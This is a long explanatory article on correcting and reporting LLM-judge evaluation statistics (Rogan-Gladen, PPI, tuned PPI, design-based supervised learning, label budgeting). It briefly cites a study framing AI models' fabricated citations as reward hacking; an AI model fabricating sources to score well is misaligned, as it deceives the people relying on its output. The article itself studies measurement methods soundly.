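Even when a judge is good enough to use, the rate estimated from its labels is usually wrong. Suppose the company has rewritten its tone criterion, and the judge now has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, where a positive is a reply that deserves to pass the tone check. Suppose also that half of the replies deserve to pass. The judge passes 90% of those and 30% of the rest, so the estimated pass rate is 60%.

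This is the earlier formula for the rate that a judge reports:

expected rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity).

The number of conversations doesn't appear in this formula, so judging more of them doesn't help. If the judge labels all 200,000, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.2 points, and the company would report 60% ± 0.2 when the truth is 50%.

The bias also depends on the true rate. This judge reports a rate that is too high when fewer than 75% of replies deserve to pass, and too low when more do. At exactly 75%, it wrongly passes 7.5% of all replies and wrongly fails another 7.5%, so the reported rate is right. A team that tested the judge on such a dataset would see no bias and might conclude that the judge's rates need no correction.

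### Rogan-Gladen: solving for the true rate

If the company knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it could run the formula backwards:

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, recommends it for LLM judges.

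In practice, the company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a labelled sample. Suppose its staff label 200 random conversations, and 100 of them deserve to pass. If the judge happens to pass 36 of the other 100 instead of the expected 30, the company will estimate specificity at 0.64, and the corrected rate will drop from 50% to 44%. The correction divides by Youden's J, which magnifies such errors. J is 0.6 here, but if it were 0.1, the correction would multiply errors by ten.

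Lee and colleagues give a variance that includes this uncertainty:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²,

where p is the judge's rate on n items, θ is the true rate, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. The labelled sample has m₁ items that people passed and m₀ that they failed. With unlimited judge labels the first term vanishes, leaving (0.000525 + 0.000225) / 0.36 ≈ 0.0021, for a 95% margin of 8.9 points. The same 200 human labels, with no judge at all, would give a margin of 6.9 points. The company would have been better off ignoring the judge.

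### PPI: subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips sensitivity and specificity. The true rate equals the judge's rate minus the judge's bias, and the company can estimate that bias by comparing the judge with people on the labelled sample:

estimate = judge's rate on everything − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample).

In a typical sample, the judge passes 60% and people pass 50%, so the estimate is 60% − 10% = 50%.

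The margin depends on how much the judge's error varies from item to item. The judge wrongly passes 15% of conversations (an error of +1), wrongly fails 5% (an error of −1) and gets the rest right. The average error is therefore 0.10, with a variance of 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. Because this is less than the human labels' variance of 0.25, estimating the judge's error takes fewer labels than estimating the pass rate directly, and the margin shrinks to 6.0 points.

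PPI also works for scores. If the judge rates tone from 1 to 10, the company again subtracts the average amount by which the judge's scores exceed the human scores. But *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that plain PPI is worse than using human labels alone when the judge's errors vary more than the human labels do.

### Tuned PPI: weighting the judge by its usefulness

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, on the judge's contribution:

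estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on everything − judge's rate on the sample).

At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives plain PPI. In the company's case, with unlimited judge labels, the variance of the estimate is

(0.25 − 0.30λ + 0.24λ²) / 200.

The 0.25 is the variance of the human labels, the 0.24 is the variance of the judge's labels, and the 0.30 is twice their covariance. The expression is smallest at λ = 0.30 / 0.48 = 0.625. The margin there is 5.5 points, about what 320 human labels would give without a judge.

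Of the conversations that the judge passes, 75% deserve to pass, compared with 12.5% of those it fails. The best weight is the difference, 0.625, which measures how much the judge's label helps predict the human one. The weight would be 0 for a useless judge.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that Rogan-Gladen fits the same formula, with λ = 1/J. The four methods therefore differ only in how much they adjust the estimate when the judge's pass rate on the sample differs from its rate on the full dataset. The table shows the results for two unlucky samples. In the first, 110 of the 200 conversations deserve to pass instead of the expected 100, and the judge makes mistakes at its usual rates. In the second, 100 deserve to pass, but the judge is unusually lenient and passes 36 of the 100 that should fail. The judge passes 63% of the sample in both cases.

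| Method | Weight λ | 95% margin | Estimate: too many good replies | Estimate: judge too lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 6.9 points | 55% | 50% |
| Tuned PPI | 0.625 | 5.5 points | 53% | 48% |
| PPI | 1 | 6.0 points | 52% | 47% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 8.9 points | 50% | 44% |

The first kind of bad luck doesn't affect the Rogan-Gladen estimate, but the second kind affects it more than the other estimates. The reverse is true of the estimate from human labels alone. Both kinds affect tuned PPI, but never by much, so it has the smallest margin.

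### When the labelled sample differs from the dataset

So far the labelled sample has been random. Now suppose that 75% of the labelled conversations deserve to pass, for example because staff labelled them last spring, before the chatbot got worse, while the rate in the full dataset is still 50%. At 75% the judge's two kinds of mistakes cancel, so its pass rate in the sample matches the human rate, and PPI leaves the judge's 60% for the full dataset unchanged. Rogan-Gladen still gives 50%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Tuned PPI gives 66%, which is worse than plain PPI, because it relies more on the human rate in the sample.

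Lee and colleagues make this their main argument for Rogan-Gladen. In a simulation with the same judge and a true rate of 50%, they varied the rate in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased. They also set out what each method assumes to be the same in the sample and the dataset:

- **Human labels alone:** the true rate.
- **PPI:** the judge's average error.
- **Rogan-Gladen:** the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
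- **Conditional calibration:** the share of the judge's passes that deserve it, and the share of its fails that don't. For yes-or-no labels and unlimited judge labels, tuned PPI gives the same answer as this method.

Any of these assumptions can fail. The next table adds two more ways a sample can go wrong. In the first, staff label 200 conversations, 160 of which the judge passed, perhaps to look for undeserved passes. In the second, they label only conversations that are easy for the judge. Here half of the dataset is easy (sensitivity 0.98, specificity 0.90) and half is hard (0.82 and 0.50), so the averages are still 0.9 and 0.7. The true rate in the dataset is 50% in every case, and the figures leave out random error.

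| Labelled sample | Human labels alone | Tuned PPI | PPI | Rogan-Gladen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% deserve to pass | 75% | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| 160 of 200 from the judge's passes | 62.5% | 50% | 42.5% | 16% |
| Easy conversations only | 50% | 55% | 56% | 57% |

Rogan-Gladen's 16% is the worst figure in the table because choosing mostly conversations that the judge passed makes the judge seem to almost never fail good replies and very often pass bad ones. Sampling by the judge's label is natural, so this is probably the more common mistake. The company can correct for it if it knows each conversation's chance of selection. The judge passed 120,000 conversations and failed 80,000, so each labeled conversation that the judge passed represents 750 conversations, and each one it failed represents 2,000. With those weights, all four methods return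 to 50%.

The sample of easy conversations is harder to fix, because hard conversations had no chance of being selected and reweighting can't make up for their absence. All three corrections fail on this sample, even though its true rate matches the dataset's. A random sample avoids the problem because it includes hard conversations in the same proportion as the dataset. The judge's errors can vary a lot from item to item without biasing any of the corrections, as long as the sample reflects that variation.

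Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the true rate changes. Their reason, that teams normally use the same judge and prompt on both sets, is weak because the judge may still be reading different text. If the chatbot got worse because an update made its replies longer or more apologetic, the judge's error rates probably changed too. The judge in the German legal benchmark did worse on answers written by models than on answers written by people. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could break their assumption, and suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long replies. That helps only if the company knows which feature matters and has enough labels in each group. Labelling a fresh random sample is usually a better use of the effort.

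### How the corrections perform in tests

Lee and colleagues first simulated the judge from the example above, with 1,000 judge labels and 200 human labels. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in about 95% of repetitions, a share called its coverage. Intervals around the judge's raw rate had almost no coverage except at a few true rates. Coverage for the corrected intervals stayed close to 95% at every rate.

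They then used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often each of six models from 2023 beats its rivals. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and they corrected its labels with a random 10% of the votes, repeating this 100 times. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models. Coverage was between 95% and 99%, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

They also tested whether using a judge improved on using human labels alone. For comparisons involving one of the models, Alpaca-13B, they measured the sensitivity and specificity of seven judges against people's votes. None was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen estimate to beat the same number of human labels used alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark with human preference labels, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough when estimating GPT-4's win rate.

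If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% for Rogan-Gladen to be more precise than human labels alone, even at a true rate of 50%, the most favourable case. At 90% each, it is more precise only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. This rules out Rogan-Gladen for the company's factual errors, which have a true rate of 5%. At that rate, with 1,000 random human labels and a 90% accurate judge, the margins of error would be 1.4 points for human labels alone, 2.3 for Rogan-Gladen, 1.9 for PPI and 1.2 for tuned PPI.

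Correction can also damage a result that was already good. Lee and colleagues checked how often each set of estimates put the six Arena models in exactly the right order:

| Judge | Labelled share | Raw labels | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's errors barely disturbed the order, so with few labels the correction mostly added noise. With more labels it helped. (The raw result fell from 86% to 61% in the last row, presumably because a larger labelled share left fewer pairs to judge.)

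### Are the efficient methods better?

The finding that no judge beat human labels is due as much to Rogan-Gladen as to the judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a random labelled sample, PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The paper also derives an estimator with the smallest variance that any standard method can reach in large samples. Tuned PPI matches this estimator for yes-or-no labels.

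For scores, their estimator can do better than tuned PPI. It replaces each judge score with the average human score for items the judge gave that score, then corrects for any remaining error. For example, people might give average scores of 4, 5 and 9 to replies that the judge scores 7, 8 and 9. A single weight can't describe this relationship, but a separate average for each judge score can. When Chen and colleagues simulated such uneven relationships, all the corrected intervals had about the right coverage, and the flexible version's were the shortest.

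Their test on real data used three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, each comparing Claude Opus 4 with another model, and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample and repeated the split 1,000 times. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% interval around the judge's raw rate never contained the true win rate. Tuned PPI and the efficient estimator had about the right coverage, with intervals 27 to 30 points wide. Plain PPI's intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and Rogan-Gladen's were 76 to 96 points wide, which is most of the possible range.

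The comparison clearly favors tuned PPI over the methods it includes, but it leaves out human labels alone. Each split had only about 41 to 49 human votes, and by the usual formula those alone would give a 90% interval at most 26 points wide. So the judges apparently added nothing here. They weren't very good, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

*PPI++* reports that tuned PPI is essentially never worse than plain PPI or human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* objects that this ignores the error from estimating the weight, λ. A team has to estimate λ from the same small sample that it uses for everything else, and a bad estimate can lose more precision than a weak judge adds. *PPI++* is right when there are 1,000 labels, because the loss is then tiny. The objection matters with 40 labels and a mediocre judge, so it's sensible in that case to calculate the human-only interval as well and to decide beforehand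 which one to report.

### Limits on the judge's error rates

When there are few human labels, another option is to rule out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to calculate plausible ranges for the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate (1 − specificity). It then finds the true rate and error rates that together best fit all the human and judge labels, keeping the error rates inside those ranges.

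This method accepts a little bias in return for a steadier estimate. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, it reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned PPI. That is roughly the improvement that 10% more human labels would give. A second version groups the items by how confident the judge is and estimates error rates separately in each group. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

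The second result is more interesting than the first because it suggests that a judge's confidence can help identify its mistakes. If the ranges used for the judge's error rates exclude the real values, collecting more data won't remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that when positives are rare, misjudging the false positive rate causes most of the error in the estimate. Their proofs cover only error rates fixed at single values, whereas the experiments used ranges calculated from the same labels as the estimate. Tuned PPI is easier to defend for a published rate.

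### Testing whether a failure rate is low enough

Sometimes the company only needs to know whether a rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate the judge would report if the true rate were at the limit, then lowers that figure to allow for uncertainty.

Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 10% of conversations contain a factual error. Positive now means "contains an error", and the judge again has 90% sensitivity and specificity, so it would flag 18% of conversations if the true rate were exactly 10%. With 1,000 labelled conversations, 50 of which contain an error, keeping the risk of a false certificate to 5% lowers the threshold by 1.6 points, to 16.4%. The judge flags 14%, so the chatbot passes.

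However, the chatbot would have passed by a wider margin on the human labels alone. The judge's rate is about 4 standard errors below its limit, while the 5% error rate in the human labels is more than 5 standard errors below 10%. Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition for the judge to help, and this judge doesn't meet it. In their experiments, tests based on PPI usually detected safe models more often than their own test did. They defend their method mainly as a way to see how a judge's error rates affect the decision. That is a fair defence, but it isn't a reason to prefer the method for making the decision.

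The 5% limit on false certificates is also only approximate, although they describe it as guaranteed for finite samples. Their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the numbers of labelled failures and successes grow. They concede that the approximation may be poor with very few labels or very rare failures, so a team with three known failures shouldn't rely on the limit.

### Reusing one labelled sample for two models

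If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every chatbot, the company can measure them once and apply Rogan-Gladen to each new version without another round of labelling, which PPI would require. Fiedler, who works at the job site Indeed, tested what happens when they differ between chatbots.

He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The questions have known answers, so he could calculate the true difference in accuracy. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better. These are the estimates in points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

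| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared sample | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, a sample for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned PPI, a sample for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

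With a shared sample, the correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and the interval was still far from zero. Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers (J = 0.38 and 0.53) than Gemma's (J = 0.09 and 0.18), and dividing by a small J magnified the mismatch.

Tuned PPI moved both judges' estimates in the right direction but overshot by about 9 or 10 points, and one of the two intervals did not contain the true rate. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the intervals but did not move the estimates much, so neither interval then contained the true rate. When a judge is this poor, tuned PPI relies mostly on the human labels, so the overshoot probably comes from the labelled questions and not from the judges.

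Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals, before sharing a sample. The difference was a clear sign against sharing for biology questions, but not for maths questions, where its interval included zero for both judges. On those maths questions, the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, with intervals that excluded zero, although the models were practically tied. A small measured difference in J therefore doesn't justify sharing a labelled sample. If the decision matters, the company should label a new sample for each chatbot version.

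### When judge labels feed a further analysis

The same problem arises inside a single dataset when the company compares groups of users. Suppose it wants to know whether the chatbot is less considerate in English than in Spanish, and half of the replies in each language deserve to pass. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 in both languages, but its specificity is 0.7 in English and only 0.5 in Spanish, perhaps because it misses some rude Spanish phrasing. The pass rates computed from its labels will be 60% in English and 70% in Spanish. With 100,000 conversations in each language, this 10-point gap will be overwhelmingly significant on any standard test.

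The company has to estimate the judge's errors separately for each language, because correcting both languages with the same overall figures would preserve or widen the false gap between them. PPI would subtract the judge's average bias of 15 points from each rate, giving 45% and 55%, so the gap would stay at 10 points. Rogan-Gladen would use the average specificity of 0.6 and give 40% and 60%, doubling the gap to 20 points.

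That becomes awkward in a regression with many explanatory variables, such as language, topic, time of day and length of conversation. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method for this called design-based supervised learning. It works in four steps:

1. **Label a sample with known probabilities.** Every conversation needs some chance of selection, though the chances may differ.
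2. **Predict the human label.** A statistical model, fitted on the labelled sample, predicts it from the judge's label and anything else that is relevant. The method splits the data so that no conversation helps to train the model that predicts its own label.
3. **Correct the prediction.** Conversations without a human label keep their predicted label. For the others, the corrected value is

   prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of selection.

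4. **Run the regression** on the corrected values.

The corrected values can look absurd. If the prediction is 1 (pass), the human label is 0 and the company labelled one conversation in 100, the corrected value is 1 − 100 = −99. The value is so large because that one conversation represents 100, and it cancels the passes that the judge wrongly gave to conversations nobody checked. Averages of the corrected values are right within every group, even if the judge is badly biased in some of them, but the individual values are useless for deciding about a single conversation.

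In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% intervals in a later regression contained the true value only 40% of the time. They then tested the correction method on 18 real datasets. For detecting misinformation, the language model's labels were 78% accurate. The rate estimated from them was off by 9 points on average, and the uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias and a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxic text, where the model was only 57% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points instead of 5.0. The method protected the estimate from the judge's errors in both cases, but it saved little human labelling when the judge was poor. Those models are old, and a better judge would save more.

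The method applies when the judge's label is the outcome being analyzed. If the company instead uses the tone label to explain something else, such as whether users come back, it needs a different correction. The method also depends on the human labels being correct.

### How often do judge labels change a study's conclusion?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured this on 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels and used those labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels gave.

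Even the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and small models about half the time. The 31% is an average that gives equal weight to false discoveries and to real effects that the labels missed or reversed. Misses were more common than false discoveries. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for political ideology with some models. The error rate was highest, approaching 70%, for hypotheses near the threshold of statistical significance. Some of those errors matter little, since a result that moves from just below the threshold to just above it has hardly changed. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, are no longer current.

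Better judges won't necessarily solve this problem. Label accuracy accounted for only 8% of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could explain, while the task accounted for 21%. The risk also had no correlation with how well human labellers agreed. An accurate judge can still create a false difference between groups if its few mistakes fall mostly in one group, as in the example with English and Spanish.

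A dishonest researcher could produce much worse errors by choosing whichever model and prompt gave the desired result. With 18 models and a handful of prompts for each task, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and a significant result in the opposite direction for 68% of the real effects. An honest team that tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most interesting finding runs some of the same risk.

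Their tests of 21 remedies support using human labels. With 100 human labels and no judge, about 10% of the hypotheses without a real effect looked significant, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and judge labels without correcting them. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning brought false discoveries down to the expected level, but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Much of that increase is unavoidable, because a hundred human labels can't establish a small effect, and the uncorrected analysis found more real effects partly by treating thousands of unreliable labels as certain.

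Before it compares any groups, the company should therefore choose its judge and prompt on the labelled sample and write down which comparisons it plans to make. If it later tries another prompt, it should report the results from both.

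## Deciding how many human labels to collect

All of these corrections need human labels, which are the expensive part, so the company has to decide how many to collect. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026; not the Kim of Han and Kim) criticises the usual approach, in which a team labels whatever items are convenient, shows that the judge agrees with people, and then reports a final figure based on the judge's results alone, without justifying how many items it labelled.

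Kim proposes a design with two stages. The judge labels all N items, then people label a random n of them, with selection probabilities that the team sets beforehand. Both sets of labels enter the estimate, through the same kind of correction as in design-based supervised learning, so a poor judge makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. If every item has the same chance of selection,

variance ≈ (σ² / N) × [1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − R²)],

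where σ² is the variance of the human labels and R² is the share of their variation that the judge's labels predict. For yes-or-no labels, R² is the squared correlation between the two. The 1 in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people labelled all N items. The other term is the penalty for labelling only n, and it shrinks as the judge gets better at predicting people.

The effective sample size, n*, is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. Setting the variance equal to σ²/n* and solving for n gives

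n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N).

Suppose a team wants the precision of 200 human labels, R² is 0.7 and the judge labels 2,000 items. It needs 60 / 0.93, or about 65 human labels. Judging more items moves the denominator closer to 1, but n can never fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. The formula gives these requirements for an effective sample size of 200:

| R² | 400 items judged | 2,000 items judged | Floor |
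| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 67 | 44 | 40 |

The judge for the company's rewritten tone criterion has an R² of 0.375. Estimating the pass rate to within 5 points would take about 384 human labels without the judge and 240 with it.

Factual errors are harder to estimate. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity has an R² of 0.64 when half the conversations contain an error, but only 0.25 when 5% do, because most of its flags are then false alarms. To estimate a 5% error rate to within 1 percentage point, the company would need about 1,825 human labels without the judge and 1,370 with it, which would save about 38 hours of reading at five minutes a conversation. Having the judge label only a random 20,000 of the 200,000 conversations would work nearly as well for this purpose, raising the requirement to about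 1,400 human labels.

### Dividing labels between criteria and groups

Each criterion that the company reports separately needs its own calculation. If R² is 0.8 for refusals and 0.3 for tone, an effective sample size of 200 takes at least 40 labels for refusals and 140 for tone. Using the average R² of 0.55 would give 90 labels for each, which is more than necessary for refusals but too few for tone, where the effective sample size would be only about 129. Since reading the conversation takes most of the time, the company could have people read 140 conversations and label each one for both criteria.

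When the judge predicts people's labels better on some conversations than others, say on refund requests than on health questions, the company can estimate one overall rate with fewer labels by taking more of them from the group where the judge is worse. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, R² of 0.8 and 0.3, and a target of 200. The best split takes 33 labels from the group with the higher R² and 61 from the other, 94 in all. Another split that meets the target needs 195 labels because it takes 150 from the group with the higher R².

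How labels are split between the two groups usually matters less than that contrast suggests. By the same formula, labelling an equal share of each group takes about 101 labels, only seven more than the best split. The best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of 1 − R², so a group with four times as much unpredicted variation should be sampled at only twice the rate. The largest saving Kim reports over an even split is 12.9%, for a judge with an R² of 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With R² values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is barely 2%.

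These savings assume that the human labels vary equally in both groups. When positives are rare, the company can gain much more by grouping conversations by the judge's label. The judge flagged 28,000 conversations for factual errors, and about 32% of them contain one, compared with 0.6% of the other 172,000. With 1,000 human labels, a simple random sample and tuned PPI give a margin of 1.2 points. Labeling 500 conversations from each group, and weighting each label by the number of conversations it represents, reduces the margin to 0.8 points. A simple random sample with tuned PPI would need about 2,100 labels to match that.

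The 500 unflagged conversations should contain only about three errors, and each error found would represent 344 conversations. There is roughly a 5% chance that the sample contains no errors, in which case the company would report an error rate of about 4.5% and see no sign that the judge misses errors.

*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) had too few human labels for one group of questions. It compared two sets of answers to 179 questions, and the judge found a gain in coverage of 10.0 points. Experts labelled a subset of the questions, but it included only two of the 88 on which the judge had found no difference in coverage, so each of those two represented 44 questions. After correction with the expert labels, the estimated gain was 15.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 33.0. Requiring a minimum number of labels in every group would have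 avoided most of this uncertainty.

Measuring a judge's performance on separate groups within a dataset requires enough human labels from each group. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) validated its judge on 200 responses to a safety benchmark. That was enough to estimate the judge's overall performance, but most of the benchmark's categories had too few responses for a separate estimate.

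### Estimating R² before the study

To use the formula, the company has to estimate R² before it collects its labels. Kim suggests a pilot study for this, and warns that if the pilot overestimates R², the company will collect too few labels. In the example above, if the pilot estimated R² at 0.7, the company would collect 65 labels to reach an effective sample size of 200. If R² is actually 0.5, those 65 labels give an effective sample size of 126.

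Small pilots make such errors likely. If 30 labelled items give an R² of 0.5, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.72. With 2,000 judged items and a target of 200, the company might need from 60 to 160 labels. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R² or checking a range of values. The company could also start with a random batch, recalculate R², and add more random conversations if the margin is still too wide. It should stop when the margin is narrow enough, whether or not the pass rate looks good.

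The pilot can also give too high an R² if the company uses it to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge will then fit those conversations better than new ones. If the company also uses the same labels in the final estimate, the correction will understate the judge's errors. Using R² from an earlier chatbot isn't safe either, because a judge's error rates can change with the behaviour it evaluates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI agents.

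A team that mainly wants to know how well its judge agrees with people needs a different calculation. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues derive a bound on the number of human labels needed to measure that agreement to within a chosen tolerance. According to Kim, they also found that sampling from clusters of similar items reduced the error in the measured agreement.

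### Too few positives

A sample can be large enough to estimate a rate but too small to show how often the judge misses a positive. A random sample of 100 conversations contains about five factual errors. If the judge catches four of them, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 38% to 96%. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points takes about 62 errors, or more than 1,200 random conversations.

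*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automatic checker and an LLM judge to decide whether citations were real. Together they were right 96% of the time, but a judge that always answered "real" might have done about as well. The author therefore labelled a second sample with many more fabrications. The method caught 57 of the 73 fabrications in that sample, or 78%, with an interval from 67% to 86%.

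The second sample also revealed errors that the judge could not have corrected, because it never saw the citations that the automatic checker had passed as real. The author checked 20 of these citations, and only 12 were labelled correctly. The author would not have found these errors by checking only suspicious items.

Labeling more flagged conversations doesn't necessarily help measure the judge's sensitivity, because it mostly adds errors the judge has already caught. The company's split of 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations would yield about 164 errors, compared with 50 from a simple random sample. But the margin of error on sensitivity would be about 10 points, slightly worse than the random sample's 8, because the estimate still depends on the roughly three missed errors among the unflagged conversations.

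### Small samples and evalstats

With few human labels, even the margin of error can be wrong. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested common methods in simulations and built the recommended ones into evalstats, an open-source Python package.

The bootstrap was one of the methods that did badly. It repeatedly draws new samples from the labelled items, with replacement, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. If all 30 labelled conversations pass, every new sample has a 100% pass rate too, so the standard bootstrap gives an interval of 100% to 100%. For the same labels, the Wilson interval, which evalstats uses for a single yes-or-no rate, runs from 89% to 100%.

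In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every setting with fewer than 100 items. They were also too narrow on real data from eight prompts for sorting support tickets. In repeated samples of 20 tickets, the standard bootstrap's 95% interval for the difference between two prompts contained the true difference only 88% of the time. The interval from a more elaborate version contained it 82% of the time.

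When correcting a judge's results, evalstats does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system or group. These minimums are enough for the statistical methods to work properly, but often not enough for a useful answer. Thirty human labels used alone give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on a rate near 50%. If 5% of conversations contain factual errors, there is about a one in five chance that a sample of 30 includes none of them.

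Arawjo also suggests aiming for an R² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if its R² is below 0.2. If the judge labels 300 items, an R² of 0.4 makes 30 human labels worth about 47. Kim argues that even a modest R² saves some labels. Arawjo's advice is reasonable for small samples and Kim's for large ones. Thirty labels are too few to estimate a weak judge's weight well, but with more than a thousand, the company's R² of 0.25 for factual errors still saves several hundred.

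Human labels are still necessary when agreement is high. Arawjo averaged six judges' scores for 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, these averages agreed fairly well with people's scores (weighted kappa of 0.66). A test on the judges' scores found a clear difference in quality between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had scored one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low.

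Correcting the scores with the 30 human labels per topic removed the false finding (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random selections of essays, the corrected analysis showed a difference between topics in 3.7% of them, the same as using the human labels alone. But 30 labels per topic gave an effective sample size of only 47. At that size, a simple comparison of two topics has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations, so the study would miss many real differences.

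A judge that agrees more closely with people can be more likely to produce a false finding. For scores from 1 to 5, false findings in the simulations were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because low random noise in the judge's scores makes a small systematic error look statistically significant.

### Overlap between human labellers

Kim's formula counts one human rating per item and treats it as correct. Because people disagree about tone, the company may want three people to label each conversation, which would take 720 labels for 240 conversations.

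In *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how models reason about cultural norms, three annotators each labelled 35 responses. All three labelled the same 20, and one person labelled each of the other 45. The judge matched the majority label on 18 of the 20 shared responses, or 90%, but with so few responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%.

The rate of human agreement is also uncertain if people label too few of the same conversations. Suppose two people label the same 50 of the company's 1,000 conversations and agree on about 75%. The margin of error is 12 points, so a judge that agrees with people 70% of the time could be better than a typical person or much worse. With 250 shared conversations, the margin falls to about 5 points.

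The September 2026 paper *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* studied how decisions about judges are affected when the people labeling have few items in common. According to SnipVote's AI-written summary of the paper, when pairs of people shared only 5% of items, validation led to the wrong decision about deploying a judge 25% of the time and picked the wrong judge as the best of ten 65% of the time. Picking at random would be wrong 90% of the time, and some of the wrong choices may have been nearly as good as the best judge.

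The summary's advice is to have about 25% overlap, unless a judge is close to the pass mark, and to spread the shared items across informative groups. Spreading them this way can halve the number of good judges wrongly rejected, compared with choosing them at random. These figures are a useful warning, but 25% shouldn't be treated as a general rule, because 25% of 100 conversations gives far less information than 25% of 1,000.

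The number of shared conversations is a better guide. The AltRA-Test checks whether a judge can replace a person. Omar and colleagues found that judges that passed it with 300 items often needed only about 100, with at least three labels each. The company could therefore collect three labels on each of 100 conversations chosen at random from its 240, and one on each of the rest, for 440 labels instead of 720.

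It would then have to average the labels on each shared conversation instead of taking a majority vote. If every reply seemed considerate to 70% of people, single labels would give a pass rate of 70% on average, but majority votes of three labels would give 78%. Mixing single labels with majority votes would make the pass rate depend on how many conversations got three labels.

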